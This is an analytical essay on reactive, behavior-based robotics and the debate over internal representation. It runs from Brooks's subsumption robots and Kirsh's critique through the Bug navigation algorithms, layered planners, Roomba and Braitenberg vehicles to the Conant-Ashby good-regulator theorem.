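Brooks reported that, in separate tests, Herbert found soda cans with its laser in some tens of trials, picked up cans more than 100 times, and navigated reliably over many hours of runs. In a single run that he called a finale, it traveled, found a can, picked it up and brought it back.

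One complete run shows that the design could do the task, but not how often it would succeed. Brooks blamed the hardware, whose chips worked loose in their sockets at least every 15 minutes on average. This reasonably explains why there were so few complete trips, but it also prevented anyone from learning whether the behaviors would have kept working together over a day of collecting cans. Brooks gave no count of failed grasps or wrong turns.

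Brooks wrote in 1991 that Herbert kept no state for longer than three seconds, and so showed "apparently goal directed and intentional" behavior without long-term internal state. Herbert did use very little memory, but this claim is slightly too strong. Connell's report describes a timer for the arm that ran for roughly a minute. The hand also served as a memory. While the robot carried a can home, the distance between its fingers, which a sensor could read, recorded that it had found what it was looking for.

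In his report, Connell weighs the benefits of local, stateless and independent computation against its limitations, which are easy to see in Herbert's task. The robot could not head for a can beyond the range of its laser. It had no record of the desks it had already searched, so it could return to an office with no cans while the one next door was full of them. If it passed ten cans and picked up one, it could not use what it had seen to go straight back for the other nine. Herbert could still collect a can, but a robot with a map could have collected a roomful in fewer trips.

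Brooks wrote that Herbert appeared to onlookers to plan paths and build maps but did neither. This is part of what he meant by his remark that intelligence is "in the eye of the observer".

### Walking robots and very small ones

Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, extended the approach from navigation to walking. It had no central model of its position and posture, which a conventional controller might have used to work out where each leg should go. It had no such model even for a single leg, and different parts of its network controlled the motors on the same leg. Its first layers let it stand up and then walk without sensing anything. Later layers used force sensors and whiskers to cope with rough ground, and heat sensors to follow people.

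Brooks wrote that he and his colleagues added each ability without changing the network underneath. He believed this distributed control explained why Genghis handled rough terrain so well, but he reported no comparison with a centrally controlled walker. In related work, an early six-legged robot learned to coordinate its legs, using a switch on its belly to signal failure. It reached a reliable gait after about 20 trials per leg, which took a minute or two in total.

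Two other projects showed how little computing such behavior needs. Tom and Jerry were toy cars that avoided obstacles, wandered and chased moving objects, and each car's entire program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Squirt, a robot weighing about 50 grams, ran on 1,300 bytes of code. It spiraled until it found a dark place, then waited there. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it went out in the direction the noise had come from and looked for a new place to hide.

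Squirt was simple, but it still had to store information. It moved minutes after the noise had ended, when no sensor could have detected where the noise came from, so it had to store the direction. It needed only that one fact, in a form used only for its own movement, and Brooks did not object to that kind of memory.

### What Brooks meant to reject

Many readers thought Brooks opposed all representation. In *Intelligence Without Reason* he called this criticism "invalid". He wrote that he had rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals inside the machine. He accepted that a robot could have partial models of the world, and pointed out that even the 1987 paper had allowed individual layers to extract the aspects of the world they needed. He also stated that subsumption robots could have internal state and did not have to be purely reactive.

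Brooks preferred representations that described things by their relation to the robot. He took an example from Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game. A traditional program might track a particular bee as Bee-27, whereas Pengi represented it as "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now". If a different bee took up the chase, the description applied to that one, so Pengi did not have to tell individual bees apart. Such a description would be of little help to a program that had to keep track of which bee had stung it.

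Toto, a robot programmed by Maja Mataric, went further and built a map. As it followed walls and corridors, a small group of finite state machines assigned itself to each new landmark and formed links with the groups for neighboring landmarks. The robot could then use these links to travel to a place someone chose by pressing a button. Brooks emphasized that no central program read the map and that there were no symbols to manipulate, because the map consisted of the machines that did the computing. He concluded that such systems could make predictions, form plans of a sort and have goals.

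Toto makes the reply convincing, since nobody who opposed all representation would have presented a map-building robot as a success. But Toto also narrows the original claim considerably. Its map was a lasting description of the building that another part of the robot used to reach a destination, which is most of what people ordinarily mean by a world model. Brooks's remaining objection was to models that are central, symbolic, and available for a separate program to copy and rearrange, as STRIPS did. His rejection of explicit goals is harder to reconcile with his robots, because Allen's Pathplan module had stored a destination and a person could set Toto's with a button.

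The stronger reading has persisted anyway. Quanta Magazine wrote that by the late 1980s Brooks "had given up on world models completely", and quoted his remark that explicit representations get in the way, but left out his restriction to very simple intelligence. Brooks is partly responsible, because the title *Intelligence Without Representation* and some sentences in the paper encourage that reading. A 2020 retrospective with the same main title quotes one such passage, in which he wrote that his robots had no choices to make and that the state of the world largely determined what they did.

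Brooks's more recent posts concern hype about AI rather than representation. *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype* quotes a May 2025 post that draws parallels between generative AI and humanoid robots. In a later post, Brooks remarked how quickly "AI agents" had gone from nothing to being advertised on the sides of San Francisco buses.

### How far the approach was supposed to go

In 1990 Brooks described his approach and traditional AI as "somewhat complementary", since his handled simple tasks in messy surroundings while traditional AI handled sophisticated reasoning in very simple ones. He left open whether combining them would help. A year later he denied suggestions that he was exaggerating on purpose and privately believed robots would need a mixture of the two, and he wrote that the new approach could be extended to explain all of human intelligence. He argued that putting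 a reasoning system on top of a reactive one improved performance a little but only delayed the point where the reasoning system reached its limits.

He gave no proof of this and admitted it. He wrote that both camps were relying on hope when they claimed that their methods would generalize. Useful behavior often emerged from simple parts if the designer chose them carefully, but nothing guaranteed it. One unsolved problem he listed was how to get more than about a dozen behavior modules to cooperate productively. Herbert had over 40 behaviors by Connell's count, but they avoided much of that problem because they never communicated and a fixed order of priority settled conflicts between them.

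When audiences told Brooks that his robots could not do some task, he answered that nobody faults a medical program for being unable to climb mountains, and that an elephant has intelligence worth studying even though it does not play chess. He also accused his field of "puzzlitis", a habit of testing systems on cases that rarely arise in practice. He argued that solving such cases makes a robot more complicated and so less robust at everything else.

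This is a reasonable defense of a young research program, which cannot do everything at once, but it is less persuasive for ordinary tasks. For example, a person who notices a soda can on the way into a building can go back for it an hour later, but Herbert's sensors, fingers and rules gave it no way to do this.

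## The case that reactive control fails when the needed facts cannot be sensed

Herbert could not sense a soda can that it had passed an hour earlier. The philosopher David Kirsh built the best-known reply to Brooks around facts like this, which a creature cannot sense when it needs them. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), published in the same journal volume as *Intelligence Without Representation*, Kirsh agreed that a creature can do a startling amount without reasoning, but argued that this falls well short of ordinary human life.

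If two situations produce identical sensor readings but require different actions, a controller that uses only current readings has to treat them alike, so it cannot reliably get both right. For example, a lamp flashes on the left or right as a robot enters a corridor, and the robot has to turn toward that side at the far end. By then the lamp is off, and the junction looks the same in both cases. Without memory the robot can only guess, but it can turn correctly every time if it stores one bit recording which side the lamp was on.

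Brooks could accept all of this, since he allowed his robots some internal state. The dispute is about how often such cases arise and how much a robot must store to handle them.

### Kirsh's condition for reactive success

Kirsh set two requirements for controlling an activity by sensing alone. The creature must be able to perceive enough cues from where it is, and its surroundings must constrain its choices enough that no action that looks good now does irreversible harm later. If both hold, the creature never needs to compare possible futures.

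Jigsaw puzzles, which Kirsh called "perceptually hard but intellectually simple", meet both requirements. Several pieces may fit somewhere at any moment, so the next move isn't predetermined, but the player can see whether a given piece fits a given gap. One correct placement never spoils another, so the player has no reason to look ahead. Nor does the player have to study the full shape of every piece. Someone who can't decide among five similar pieces can try one in the gap and see from the mismatch which corner to look at.

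Making room for a new pot in a full refrigerator looks like a similar task, but a dish that fits neatly on one shelf may take the only space tall enough for the pot. Kirsh listed five kinds of activity in which sensing is not enough:

- dealing with other agents, whose behavior a creature often has to predict;
- responding to things beyond the range of the senses, including future dangers;
- using information that someone has stated from a neutral point of view, such as a new recipe or a piece of advice;
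- solving problems, such as working out how many sheets of paper will wrap a package;
- creative activity that no outside stimulus triggers, such as much of conversation and music.

Many everyday tasks mix simpler activities with ones that depend on facts that cannot be sensed. To make tea for guests, a host has to prepare enough water, cups, saucers and biscuits for the number of people. Once everything is laid out, something like one of Brooks's controllers could pour and stir. Loading the tray is harder, because the right place for a cup depends on what else still has to be put on the tray, how well the cup will stack, and how steady the load must be on the way to the parlor.

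Some items on the list are stronger than others. Allen avoided slow-moving people without predicting where they would go, and Kirsh claimed only that activities with other agents "often" require prediction. The case for memory is strongest when the relevant fact is out of sensor range, because the argument from identical readings then applies directly. Advice is also a good example. Someone told that a friend has broken both legs will expect a person on crutches and can recognize the friend from far away. Herbert had no input through which anyone could tell it that the empty cans were in the next office.

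Kirsh was defending concepts rather than representation in general. Someone who has the concept "red", in this sense, can pick out what red things share and combine it with other ideas, to think of a red apple or red paint. Kirsh granted that Brooks's robots had many signals that varied with things in the world, and that a network of finite state machines might work when the future follows simply from the present. But such machines would become unreliable when the present could lead to several futures that call for different actions.

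The argument is weaker on how common these situations are. Brooks held that most actions leave no time to search through organized memories. Kirsh admitted that nobody could settle this without measuring how long a creature takes to search them, and offered intuitions instead. In one example, a driver can travel home largely on "autopilot" but has to think at the junction where two routes divide. This shows that reactive control doesn't cover the whole trip, but the driver spends far more of it steering than choosing a route. Kirsh concluded that whether 97 percent of life needs no concepts depends on how one counts abilities.

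In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called the difficult cases "representation-hungry" problems and described two types. In one, a creature has to deal with things that are absent, nonexistent or merely possible. In the other, it has to respond to a property whose instances have little in common physically. For example, a mug, a coat and a bicycle may all belong to the same person, but no simple sensor could detect that. Clark and Toribio argued that robots like Brooks's had not solved problems of either type, so their success was poor evidence about the rest of intelligence. Some philosophers have since denied that these problems require internal representations, but any alternative account still has to explain how an absent thing affects what a creature does now.

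These arguments leave Brooks's narrower claim about very simple intelligence standing, but they challenge his broader hypothesis.

### A stored reaction for every situation

A defender of reactive control could reply that a robot just needs more reactions. In 1987 the AI researcher Marcel Schoppers proposed a "universal plan", which specifies an action for every situation the robot could be in. The robot reads its sensors, looks up the action for its situation and performs it.

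In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) objected that the table would be too big, even if filling it in took no effort. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can be in 2ⁿ situations. Ten sensors give 1,024 situations, and 30 give about 1.07 billion.

A table with a billion yes-or-no entries takes up about 134 megabytes, which now fits easily on a phone. But each additional sensor doubles the table, so 60 sensors would require about 144 million gigabytes.

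A designer might hope to compress the table into a circuit, so Ginsberg counted circuits as well. In the simplest case the robot has one action, which it either takes or doesn't, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) different tables. To specify a circuit with g logic gates, the designer chooses one of 16 types for each gate and decides where each gate's two inputs and the final output come from. That allows at most

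16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits. Different tables need different circuits, so there have to be at least as many circuits as tables. For 30 sensors this works out to at least about 20 million gates for a typical table, and the number nearly doubles with each extra sensor.

In Ginsberg's test case, a robot must stack nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can stand in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Schoppers had imagined a baby who wanders around knocking blocks over, and had argued that a robot should have its responses ready in advance. Ginsberg replied that after the baby has moved the same block twice, a person will try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The best choice may depend on whose baby it is. A table of prepared responses would need separate entries for all these details.

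Ginsberg did not object to storing responses to all the reasonably likely situations, and he thought approximate tables suited activities such as locomotion and video games. He concluded that a robot also needs some way to work out what to do when the table fails.

### Chapman's 152 gates

David Chapman, who co-wrote the video-game program Pengi, replied in the same issue of the magazine with *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989). He pointed out that Ginsberg's calculation concerns arbitrary tables, in which neighboring entries are unrelated. The same reasoning would make vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities that a designer can exploit, and a system that stores a little information can exploit more of them.

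Chapman demonstrated this with Blockhead, a simulated system that copies a stack of labeled blocks. Blockhead has a visual system with five movable markers, which work like fingers pointing at places in the image, and a central circuit that moves them. If the stack to copy spells "fruitcake" from top to bottom, it works like this:

1. Blockhead places a marker on the bottom block of the original stack, which has the label "e".
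2. It places a second marker on another block labeled "e".
3. It moves a third marker up from there to the top of whatever is piled on that block.
4. If the second and third markers are on different blocks, it puts the top block on the table and checks again.
5. When the "e" is clear, it moves the block to the new stack, and a fourth marker records where the top of that stack is. The fifth marker stays on the table.
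6. It moves the first marker up one block, to "k", and repeats the process. When that marker reaches empty space, the copy is complete.

Chapman ran Blockhead with 45 blocks, which can stand in about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. Its central circuit needs only 152 gates because it ignores nearly everything about the arrangement. For example, when Blockhead clears a pile off a block, what the pile consists of doesn't matter.

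The comparison somewhat understates Blockhead's complexity, because the 152 gates exclude the visual system. Finding a block labeled "e" in a real image is a substantial task, but Chapman's program looked it up directly in the simulation's data. Ginsberg had already complained about a similar shortcut by Nils Nilsson, who solved the fruitcake problem by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished. Chapman's operations are more general than those sensors, since a system could use "find" and "move up" for many tasks.

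Blockhead is a convincing answer to Ginsberg's objection about size, but not to Kirsh's about hidden facts. All 45 blocks are in view, and Blockhead can undo any move. If the only spare "k" were in a closed drawer, Blockhead's search for it would fail, and no part of its circuit could respond by opening drawers. Chapman accepted that many tasks require people to make and use plans. He also rejected the common description of Pengi as reactive, because its visual system stored information from one moment to the next.

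### A robot caught in a U

Blockhead's markers are a very small memory. A navigation problem shows more exactly how much difference a small memory can make.

Suppose a robot's goal is ten meters due east, behind a U-shaped obstacle that opens to the west. The obstacle's walls are one meter thick, and the space inside is three meters deep and four meters wide. The inner face of the back wall is six meters from the robot's starting point. The obstacle's perimeter, inside and out, is 26 meters.

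A robot that always heads straight for the goal drives into the U and stops at the back wall, four meters from the goal. This is worse than Allen's stall at a flat wall, because a small push to one side doesn't help. The goal is still due east of the middle of the wall, so the robot slides back there. To get out, it has to retreat until it is more than seven meters from the goal.

Wall following alone doesn't solve the problem. Lumelsky and Stepanov (1986), in *Dynamic Path Planning for a Mobile Automaton with Limited Information*, considered a natural rule: go toward the goal, turn left and follow the boundary after hitting an obstacle, and leave the boundary as soon as the way toward the goal is clear. In the U, the robot follows the back wall to the corner and turns left along the arm. Once there is a little free space between it and the back wall, the way toward the goal is clear, so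 the robot heads for the goal, hits the back wall again close to the corner, and repeats this forever.

Lumelsky and Stepanov designed two algorithms, Bug1 and Bug2, that always escape. The robot has a touch sensor and is given its own position and the goal's. Their longer paper, *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles* (1987), limits the robot's memory to "a few computer words".

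1. The robot drives six meters east, hits the back wall and stores its position.
2. It follows the entire boundary, 26 meters, until it returns to that position. On the way it keeps updating three values: the closest point to the goal so far, the distance walked since the hit, and the distance walked since that closest point.
3. The closest point turns out to be the middle of the back wall's outer face, three meters from the goal. The robot uses the stored distances to choose the shorter way there. In this symmetrical case, both ways are 13 meters.
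4. It leaves the obstacle and drives the last three meters.

The total is 6 + 26 + 13 + 3 = 48 meters. Lumelsky and Stepanov proved that the path never exceeds

D + 1.5 × (p₁ + p₂ + …)

where D is the straight-line distance from start to goal and each p is the perimeter of an obstacle near enough to the goal for the robot to meet it. Here the limit is 10 + 1.5 × 26 = 49 meters. The proof follows the steps. The robot walks around each obstacle once and then at most halfway around again. The straight parts add up to no more than D, because the robot always leaves an obstacle closer to the goal than it was when it arrived. For the same reason it never returns to an obstacle it has left, so it can't loop.

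The algorithm can work with even less information. LaValle (2020) notes that a robot can tell it has completed a circuit when its reading of the goal repeats, so it doesn't have to leave a marker. If the robot could not work out which way back was shorter, the 1.5 in the formula would become 2.

Bug2 may find a shorter route because it follows the boundary only until it crosses the original line from start to goal at a point closer to the goal than where it hit the obstacle. In the U, this gives a path of 6 + 13 + 3 = 22 meters. But if an obstacle crosses the line n times, Bug2 may have to follow parts of the boundary up to n/2 times. For a maze-like obstacle with a 26-meter perimeter and ten crossings, the upper limit on its path would be 10 + 5 × 26 = 140 meters, while Bug1's would still be 49.

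A robot running Bug1 can also discover that a goal is unreachable. If it has gone all the way around an obstacle, and the straight line to the goal from the nearest point on that circuit leads into the obstacle, then the obstacle encloses either the robot or the goal. The robot can correctly give up without having stored the obstacle's shape.

These results limit Kirsh's argument. Kirsh thought that a creature backing out of a dead end would have to recognize places from the opposite direction, and would therefore need records more abstract than snapshots. A Bug robot recognizes a place by its coordinates, so it doesn't need a record of what the place looks like. It does need facts that its touch sensor can't detect, but a few numbers are enough to represent them.

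However, the guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the robot is a point on a flat surface, the obstacles stay still, and the robot's position estimate is exact. Dead reckoning on a real robot drifts, so it might not recognize its starting point after a long circuit. The stored closest point could also be wrong if somebody moved the obstacle during the circuit, much as Shakey's model could be.

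### What a map would add

A large memory wouldn't guarantee that a robot did much better on its first visit to the U. Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that for any algorithm, whatever it stores, someone can design a scene in which the robot has to travel almost D plus the full perimeters of the obstacles.

The proof uses a long dead-end corridor with the robot at the closed end and the open end facing away from the goal. Only the stretches of wall that the robot touches count as obstacles, since it would have behaved the same way without the rest. A robot that follows one wall to the opening therefore makes that whole wall count, and then has to travel back along the outside of it. A robot that made a perfect map would have the same trouble, because its map can't include a wall it has not yet encountered.

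On later trips, a robot running Bug1 still travels 48 meters each time, although the shortest way around the U is about 12.5 meters, because it keeps nothing from the previous trip. Over ten trips it would travel 480 meters. A robot that explored in the same way once and then used a map would travel about 160 meters. *Multidimensional online robot motion* points out that Bug1's path can be arbitrarily long compared with the shortest one, so the gap can be much wider.

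Some forms of memory hold more than a few numbers but less than a map. In the simulations of *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory* (2026), an agent looks for a goal on a ten-by-ten grid and can detect only which cell it is in. Without memory, it reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 45.9 percent of trials, and otherwise mostly went around in circles. A short-term memory that discouraged it from reentering recently visited cells raised this to 99.9 percent, although the memory stored no layout or goal position. When the memory lasted only 30 steps, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of trials.

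This improvement is partly due to the agent's poor initial performance. On a three-by-three grid, a learning rule that made its moves more random was enough to raise its success rate from 46.0 to 84.1 percent. More memory did not always help. When the agent had to visit three goals in a maze and return to its starting point, a very long memory lengthened its route by steering it away from corridors it needed to use again.

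The Bug algorithms and this agent refute the idea that a robot never needs to store anything about where it has been, but they don't count against Brooks's own, weaker position.

### Toto's map inside the behaviors

Toto, Maja Mataric's map-building robot, could return to places far beyond the range of its sensors. Her thesis, *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990), describes three layers. The lowest uses reflex-like rules to make the robot follow the edges of rooms and objects. The middle layer detects landmarks from the robot's own motion. For example, if Toto has been moving straight for a while with something close on its right, it is probably next to a wall. The top layer builds the map of linked landmark behaviors.

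Toto found routes by passing signals through these links. Suppose it is at landmark C and its goal is landmark G. One route, through A, is 4 + 3 = 7 meters long, and the other, through B, is 1 + 5 = 6 meters long.

1. G sends a signal to its neighbors, A and B.
2. Each of them adds its distance from G and passes the signal on. C receives a signal through A with a total of seven meters and one through B with a total of six.
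3. C chooses the smaller total, and Toto sets off toward B.
4. If Toto finds the way from B to G blocked, it updates the map, and the next round of signals leads it back through A.

The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the map. The landmark behaviors all compare themselves simultaneously with what the robot is detecting, so the time Toto needs to locate itself doesn't grow with the map. According to *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*, Mataric tested the robot in a cluttered office in more than 40 trials over two months, recording its path with a marker pen attached to its base.

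Toto is compatible with Brooks's objection to central models, but it counts against the stronger hypothesis, because boundary following alone could not have taken the robot to a chosen place. However, Toto could travel only to landmarks it had already found, and its map recorded nothing else, such as which offices had cans.

### Why robot builders added planners

Other builders went further and restored a separate planner. Gat traced this decision to the limits of Herbert and its immediate successors. He called Herbert very unreliable and wrote that there was no record of it ever retrieving a can flawlessly. That claim is hard to reconcile with the complete run Brooks reported, unless that run had faults.

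Reliability was the easier problem. Tooth, a 1989 robot about the size of a sheet of paper, looked for foam coffee cups and carried them to a light bulb used as a beacon. It ran on two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. An outdoor robot, Rocky III, used the same control method a year later, and the two ran for many dozens of trials without failing. Their higher layers gave the lower layers advice rather than overriding the lower layers' signals. Tooth's task was also easier than Herbert's, since Herbert had to find its cans with a laser vision system.

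The remaining problem was that nobody could give Tooth or Rocky III a new task without rewriting its program. Three groups solved this at about the same time, more or less independently, and arrived at nearly the same design. Jonathan Connell, who had programmed Herbert, led one of these efforts. The design has three layers:

- a controller, which connects sensors to motors through simple behaviors such as wall following;
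- a sequencer, which chooses the behavior to run at each moment and responds when one fails;
- a deliberator, which does slow work such as planning while the other two keep running.

Gat explained the division by what each layer stores. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores information about the past, and the deliberator stores predictions about the future. Stored information can become false, so the controller soon discards whatever it keeps. But storing too little also causes errors. A sonar beam that strikes a smooth wall at a shallow angle bounces away from the robot, so the robot stops detecting the wall. A purely reactive robot might then hit the wall, but one that remembers it for a few seconds will not.

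Gat's robot Alfred, which competed in a 1993 contest, is a good test of what the planner added. In one event, robots had to find their way out of a furnished office and cross an area full of boxes. Alfred needed no planning for this and came second. In the other, a robot received a map of a maze but not its own location in it, and had to find a coffeepot and deliver it.

Many places in a maze produce similar readings from a ring of sonars, so Alfred couldn't find its position from a single set. It found a wall, followed it, and recorded each turn. The deliberator compared the sequence of turns with the map until only one place matched. It then planned routes to the possible locations of the coffeepot and on to the delivery point. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although a person had to tell it when the pot was nearby because its sensors couldn't detect it.

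One contest is weak evidence, but the maze required a record of the past and information from someone else's point of view, both of which Kirsh had said reactive control lacks. The result also counts against Chapman's 1989 prediction that combining a classical planner with a reactive system would join the worst features of both. Alfred's planner was a simple exhaustive search, which Gat called "trivial and uninteresting", but it was good enough because the other layers dealt with the walls, the noise and the collisions.

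Gat concluded that researchers had shown planning to be insufficient for intelligent behavior, and that some had wrongly inferred it was unnecessary. The three-layer robots support Brooks on fast control, since their lowest layer stores little and makes no plans. But they are evidence against his broader hypothesis, and against his view that adding a reasoning system to a reactive one brings only a small improvement.

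### Robot vacuum cleaners

Kirsh predicted that any plausible household robot would have to use symbolic representations at least some of the time. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, released in 2002 by iRobot, a company Brooks had cofounded, was the first household robot to sell in large numbers, and its early models did not use them. They had no map of the home and instead moved in spirals, followed walls, and turned away in a new direction after bumping into something.

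The Roomba is only a partial counterexample to Kirsh, who had in mind a robot that could make a midnight snack and weigh taste against diet. Vacuuming comes much closer to meeting Kirsh's condition for reactive success, because cleaning one patch of floor never makes it harder to clean another, and a poor choice of direction only wastes time. The main fact the robot cannot sense is which parts of the floor it has already cleaned, and it can do without this if it wanders for long enough.

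A simple calculation shows how much the missing fact slows a cleaning robot. Suppose the robot cleans three square meters a minute in a room of 30 square meters. With a map and straight rows, it would finish in ten minutes. If its passes fall at random instead, it misses about e^(−k) of the floor after sweeping k times the room's area. It has cleaned 63 percent of the floor after ten minutes, 86 percent after 20, and 95 percent after 30, and it needs about 46 minutes to reach 99 percent. This is an idealization. Real robots also follow walls, which helps at the edges, but they may rarely get through a narrow doorway, so some rooms would be cleaned much less than others.

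Mapping became attractive as the necessary sensors and processors became cheap. Neato Robotics introduced a vacuum cleaner with a laser scanner in 2010, and iRobot's Roomba 980 of 2015 used a camera to build a map and clean in rows. A map saves time and battery power and lets the robot return to its charger and then resume where it stopped. Later models let owners choose which rooms to clean, which solves on a small scale the problem Gat identified in Tooth. The robots still use bumpers and stair-edge sensors because a map doesn't show new obstacles, such as a shoe somebody has just dropped.

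The early Roomba cleaned floors without a map, which is good evidence for Brooks's claim that a robot can do useful work in an ordinary home without a model of it. Manufacturers later found a map worth adding, even for such a forgiving task. That doesn't refute Brooks's claim, but it counts against the stronger hypothesis that models mostly get in the way.

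## The case that purposes and models are attributed by an observer

An early Roomba stored no goal of a clean floor, but "it is trying to clean the room" describes its behavior well and helps predict it. Some researchers conclude that a machine's purposes and beliefs belong partly to an observer's description of it. Brooks made a similar point about his own robots in *Intelligence Without Representation*, writing that a robot's layers interact and a coherent pattern of behavior emerges "in the eye of an observer". He held that only the observer credits the robot with a central controller or a central model.

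A cautious version of this view is that observers often guess wrongly about what is inside a machine. A bolder version is that some machines believe or want things only in the sense that such descriptions fit them. The evidence for the cautious version predates Brooks's robots.

### Walter's tortoises

By December 1949, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter had built two small robots in Bristol, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. He wanted to test whether complicated behavior could come from rich connections among a few parts rather than from a large number of parts. Each tortoise had just two vacuum tubes, which stood in for nerve cells, and two sensors. One was a photocell that always faced the way the driving wheel pointed, and the other was a switch that closed when something pushed the shell. Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, printed Walter's own notes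 on the four patterns of behavior that resulted:

- With no light in view, the tortoise drove at half speed while its steering motor turned the wheel and photocell around and around, so it moved in loops.
- When the photocell detected a moderate light, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove at full speed, roughly toward the light.
- When the light was very bright, the steering started again and the tortoise veered away.
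- When the shell touched something, the tubes switched the motors back and forth about once a second. The tortoise butted, turned and recoiled until it was free, and did not respond to light in the meantime.

Walter described the results in much grander terms. A tortoise halfway between two equal lights did not get stuck, because its turning photocell always detected one light before the other. This behavior was described as "free-will" in the caption to a photograph of it. Walter also noticed a strange effect in front of mirrors, caused by a headlamp he had connected to the steering motor as an indicator.

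1. While the steering motor runs, the headlamp is on.
2. The photocell turns toward the mirror and detects the lamp's reflection, so the steering stops and the lamp goes out.
3. The reflection disappears, so the steering starts again and the lamp comes back on.

The tortoise flickered and jigged at its reflection, although no part of its circuit distinguished its own lamp from any other light. Two tortoises that met face to face flickered in a similar way. Walter wrote in 1950 that a biologist who saw an animal respond this way to its reflection could fairly conclude that it recognized itself.

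Holland compared the photographs with their captions, which Walter wrote or at least approved. In one photograph, Elsie circles a lamp at a distance, and the caption describes a search for the best level of light. Holland pointed out that the tortoise would have left much the same track if its photocell had simply kept losing the light, in which case Elsie was failing to reach the lamp rather than keeping a sensible distance from it. The photograph in front of a mirror is no better as evidence. Elsie was carrying a candle to trace her path, and it was far brighter than the headlamp and never went out. The track looks more like repeated approaches and bumps.

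The captions therefore attributed purposes that the photographs could not establish, even though Walter had designed the circuit.

### Wiring a vehicle

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler machines in his 1984 book *Vehicles*, mostly as thought experiments. An early one has two light sensors at the front and a separate motor for each rear wheel. The example below uses Braitenberg's wiring with made-up numbers.

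1. Connect the left sensor to the right motor and the right sensor to the left motor, so that more light makes a wheel turn faster.
2. Place a lamp ahead and to the left. The left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4.
3. The right wheel now runs at six centimeters per second and the left at four. If the wheels are ten centimeters apart, the vehicle turns left, toward the lamp, at about 11 degrees per second.
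4. As the vehicle gets closer, both readings rise. At readings of 31 and 29 it is moving six times as fast as at the start, and it hits the lamp.

Braitenberg called this vehicle aggressive. Changing the wiring produces three other characters. In the last two rows of the table, light slows the wheels because each wheel runs at 10 minus the reading from the sensor wired to it.

| Connections | Effect of light | Left and right wheel speeds | What follows | Braitenberg's description |
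|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Faster | 4 and 6 | Turns toward the lamp and hits it at speed | Aggression |
| Straight | Faster | 6 and 4 | Turns away and slows down in the dark | Fear |
| Straight | Slower | 4 and 6 | Turns toward the lamp and stops facing it | Love |
| Crossed | Slower | 6 and 4 | Turns away and may leave for another light | Exploration |

At the moment the table describes, the aggressive vehicle and the loving one have identical wheel speeds. To tell them apart, an observer has to wait and see whether the vehicle speeds up or slows down. The labels are still useful, because someone who correctly calls a vehicle loving can predict that it won't smash the lamp. But the observer can choose them quite freely. Braitenberg called one vehicle an explorer, and Motz, Goldstein and Smith (2012) described the same vehicle as "promiscuous" in *Understanding Behaviour from the Ground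 Up*.

Motz and colleagues also showed an introductory psychology class a small Lego robot that followed three rules. By default it drove forward for a few seconds and then turned gently. If it touched an obstacle, it backed up and turned away. If it detected a bright light, it drove forward at full speed and played a jingle. The students, who knew nothing about the rules, called the robot frustrated, confused, happy and afraid of the dark. They later built their own robots, which all ran the same program. Some looked smart and others dumb, but they differed only in their bodies, for example in how they moved and where their sensors were.

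People do ascribe intentions to robots, but less readily than this teaching exercise with 25 students suggests. The lecturers made such answers more likely by asking what the robot was doing and by giving it large eyes that served no function. When Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch tested an abstract robotic object, people only sometimes ascribed intentions to it. Expressive movement made them do so more often, but only when the robot's behavior was surprising.

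Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007) quotes Braitenberg's general explanation for such mistakes. He wrote that people cannot be certain how a machine works without looking inside it, and that when they guess, they tend to overestimate how complex the mechanism is.

Examining or altering a machine's internals does settle some questions, however. Walter worked out that two nerve cells could be active or drive each other in seven ways. An observer could identify four of them by watching, but had to interfere with the connections to identify the other three. Similarly, if someone deleted Shakey's statement that a door joins two rooms, STRIPS would stop planning routes through that door. Shakey therefore has an explicit model regardless of who is watching. The bolder version of the observer view has to rest on machines that contain no such statements.

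### What Conant and Ashby proved

A well-known theorem seems to imply that even those machines must contain a model if they work well. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that regulation requires making a model. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, insofar as it is successful and efficient at keeping its owner alive.

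In their setup, events s occur in a system with fixed probabilities, a regulator responds to each event with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The best regulators are those that make the outcome as predictable as possible. Formally, they minimize its entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. This measures constancy rather than quality, so a house that is always freezing gets a perfect score.

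For example, suppose the weather is cold or warm with equal probability. With the heater on, a room reaches 20 degrees in cold weather and 30 in warm. With the heater off, it reaches 10 in cold weather and 20 in warm. A regulator that heats only in cold weather keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero. If the heater were always on, the room would be at 20 degrees half the time and 30 the other half, and the entropy would be one bit.

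Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same event with the same action, so its action is a function of the event, r = h(s). Suppose a regulator sometimes heats in cold weather and sometimes doesn't, and the two actions lead to different temperatures. It could make the outcome more predictable by shifting toward the action that leads to the more common temperature, so it can't be among the best. So in any of the best regulators, all the actions that follow a given event lead to the same outcome, and a designer can simplify the regulator by keeping just one action for each event.

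Conant and Ashby called the regulator a model because its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping". But a function can give the same output for every input. Suppose the heater is in a deep cellar that, unheated, stays at 12 degrees in any weather. The policy "always off" produces an entropy of zero and could hardly be simpler. Its function h maps both cold and warm weather to "off". This policy satisfies the theorem, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

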